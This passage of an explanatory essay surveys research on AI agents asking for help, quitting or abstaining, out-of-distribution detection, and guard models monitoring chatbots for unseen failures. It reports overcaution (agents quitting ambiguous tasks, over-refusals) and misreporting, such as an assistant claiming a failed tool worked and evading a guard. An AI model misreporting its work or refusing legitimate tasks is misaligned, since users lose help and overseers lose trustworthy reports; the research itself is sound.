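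Up to constants and logarithms, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps falls short of the mentor's by T^(−1/(2n+1)), and it asks T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, where n is how many numbers describe a situation. The shortfall and the share of steps with a question both tend to zero, but can do so very slowly. For a million steps, the formulas give a shortfall of 0.01 and 100,000 questions when n = 1, and a shortfall of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions when n = 10. Halving the share of steps with a question takes 64 times as many steps when n = 1 and about four trillion times as many when n = 10. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without gambling, but the bound doesn't guarantee that this happens within a useful time for a complex task.

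*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds where an action can permanently change what is possible later. Without help, such an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and be unable to tell which is which. With a mentor, its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The shortfall is measured against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it includes reward the agent loses through irreversible mistakes.

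Both theorems assume a mentor who can answer before the agent acts, and the safety guarantee is only as good as the mentor. They also assume the agent can measure similarity perfectly. If two situations that look almost identical require opposite actions, as with the licensed pharmacy's pill bottle and the counterfeiter's, L has to be very large and the guarantee is weak.

When no mentor is available, an agent can abstain. Plaut describes a theorem he proved with Liaw about this case. The agent earns nothing when it abstains and may lose heavily when it acts in an unfamiliar state. It acts only within a certain distance of familiar states and stops acting in any part of that region where the results are bad. This resembles exploration from a pessimistic safe set, except that the agent may make limited mistakes. The proof assumes that rewards fall gradually as states become less familiar.

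### Permission to quit

Language model agents can abstain too if their instructions allow it. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete user requests. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Each model did the tasks under three conditions: with ordinary instructions, with an added sentence saying it could quit, and with an added list of situations in which it must quit, such as needing more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

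The bare permission raised safety by an average of 0.17, and the detailed list raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. Here are four of the models, with scores before and after they received the detailed list:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
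| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the loss for models that used the option to quit. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 in helpfulness and gained 0.64 in safety. The six open models, most of which rarely quit, gained slightly in helpfulness and only 0.15 in safety. The proprietary models' gain in safety still outweighs their loss in helpfulness, but most of them started with low helpfulness scores. A score of 1 means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted. GPT-5 is the most encouraging case, since it started out much more helpful and became safer by quitting about one task in eight.

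An agent that immediately quit every task would get a perfect safety score, and every task in this test had a gap or ambiguity that could justify quitting. The results therefore don't show how often these agents would abandon ordinary tasks for no reason. Plaut, who supervised the project, also points out that the experiment lacked a prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the safety warning may have produced some of the gain.

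Asking a question is usually more useful than quitting, but agents are poor at recognising when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that a task requires. Agents that passed 75 to 89% of tasks with full information passed only 4 to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. The benchmark scores both whether agents ask when they need to and whether their questions are necessary, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score improved its questions and its task completion, and the gains carried over to other domains.

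Greater reasoning ability doesn't automatically help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary details, and found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. Like Mythos 5 in the replayed attack, these models fail to act on something they can recognise.

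### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected

Before a system can treat an unfamiliar case with caution, it has to detect that the case is unfamiliar. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. The detector learns from familiar inputs alone and must then distinguish them from kinds of input that were not in its training data.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones in every setting. Some errors are inevitable if the two kinds of input overlap, and learning to tell them apart may be impossible even if they don't.

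*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) identifies conditions under which detection works. Suppose a detector is trained on temperatures of 20.0 and 20.1 degrees. If unfamiliar readings can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, it can't determine whether 20.05 is familiar, and more examples only move the problem to smaller gaps. But if every unfamiliar reading is more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones, the detector can accept everything within τ of an example and flag the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar reading, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate.

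This can take a huge number of examples. If familiar inputs fill a range ten times as wide as τ in each measurement, dividing the range into cells of width τ gives ten cells for one measurement and ten billion for ten. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without a gap if the probabilities of familiar or unfamiliar inputs vary smoothly enough.

An AI system may not detect a dangerous change in its environment. Plaut reports an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped over it and ran to the right-hand wall, because it had learned to reach the wall rather than the coin. The experimenters then let the agent hand control to a mentor when it detected something unfamiliar. Two elaborate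 kinds of detector did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because moving a small coin hardly changes the image.

The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so agents that took longer were more likely to get help. The second method works only because running to the wrong place does no damage in CoinRun. If the wall had been deadly, help would often have come too late.

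### Detection in language models

Researchers can rarely tell which inputs are new to a commercial guard model, because its training data are so extensive. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about the results of a software tool. Every use of a tool in the training data succeeded, so the guard learned that conversations with tools were safe. When a tool failed in one test and the assistant told the user that it had worked, the guard missed the lie.

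The guards alone caught 39% of the new failures. Feng and colleagues added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures how poorly a language model predicts the conversation, and the other how far the model's internal representation of it is from those of the training examples. The combination caught 45%, a larger improvement than from using a guard model 20 times the size.

More than half of the new failures still got through. Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, 1,000 of which contain a new kind of failure, and sets its threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. At these rates, its reviewers would find 450 failures instead of 390, among roughly 10,000 false alarms. Unusual but harmless conversations would add more false alarms. Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations in Swahili in their benchmark to measure this effect. Developers can prevent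 these alarms by adding such conversations to the training data, but the guard then has to judge them correctly by itself.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a filter that learns only from safe text. The filter compares each new text with about 40,000 ordinary requests to chatbots and flags it if it is too different, much as a conservative concept would. When set to catch 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the filter wrongly flagged 2% of safe texts, compared with 75% for the best specialised safety model.

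That comparison may make the filter look better than it is, because the safe texts came from the same kind of source as its training data and the offensive ones came from Twitter. A filter that could only tell tweets from chatbot requests might also score well. But Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer over-refusals than traditional methods on a separate test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and the difference in sources doesn't explain that result.

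The argument for the method depends on the claim that attacks must depart from ordinary language to work. This is plausible for jailbreaks written in code or strange formats, but false for a fraudster's request for an ordinary-looking office email, because such a request contains no unfamiliar text for a detector to flag.
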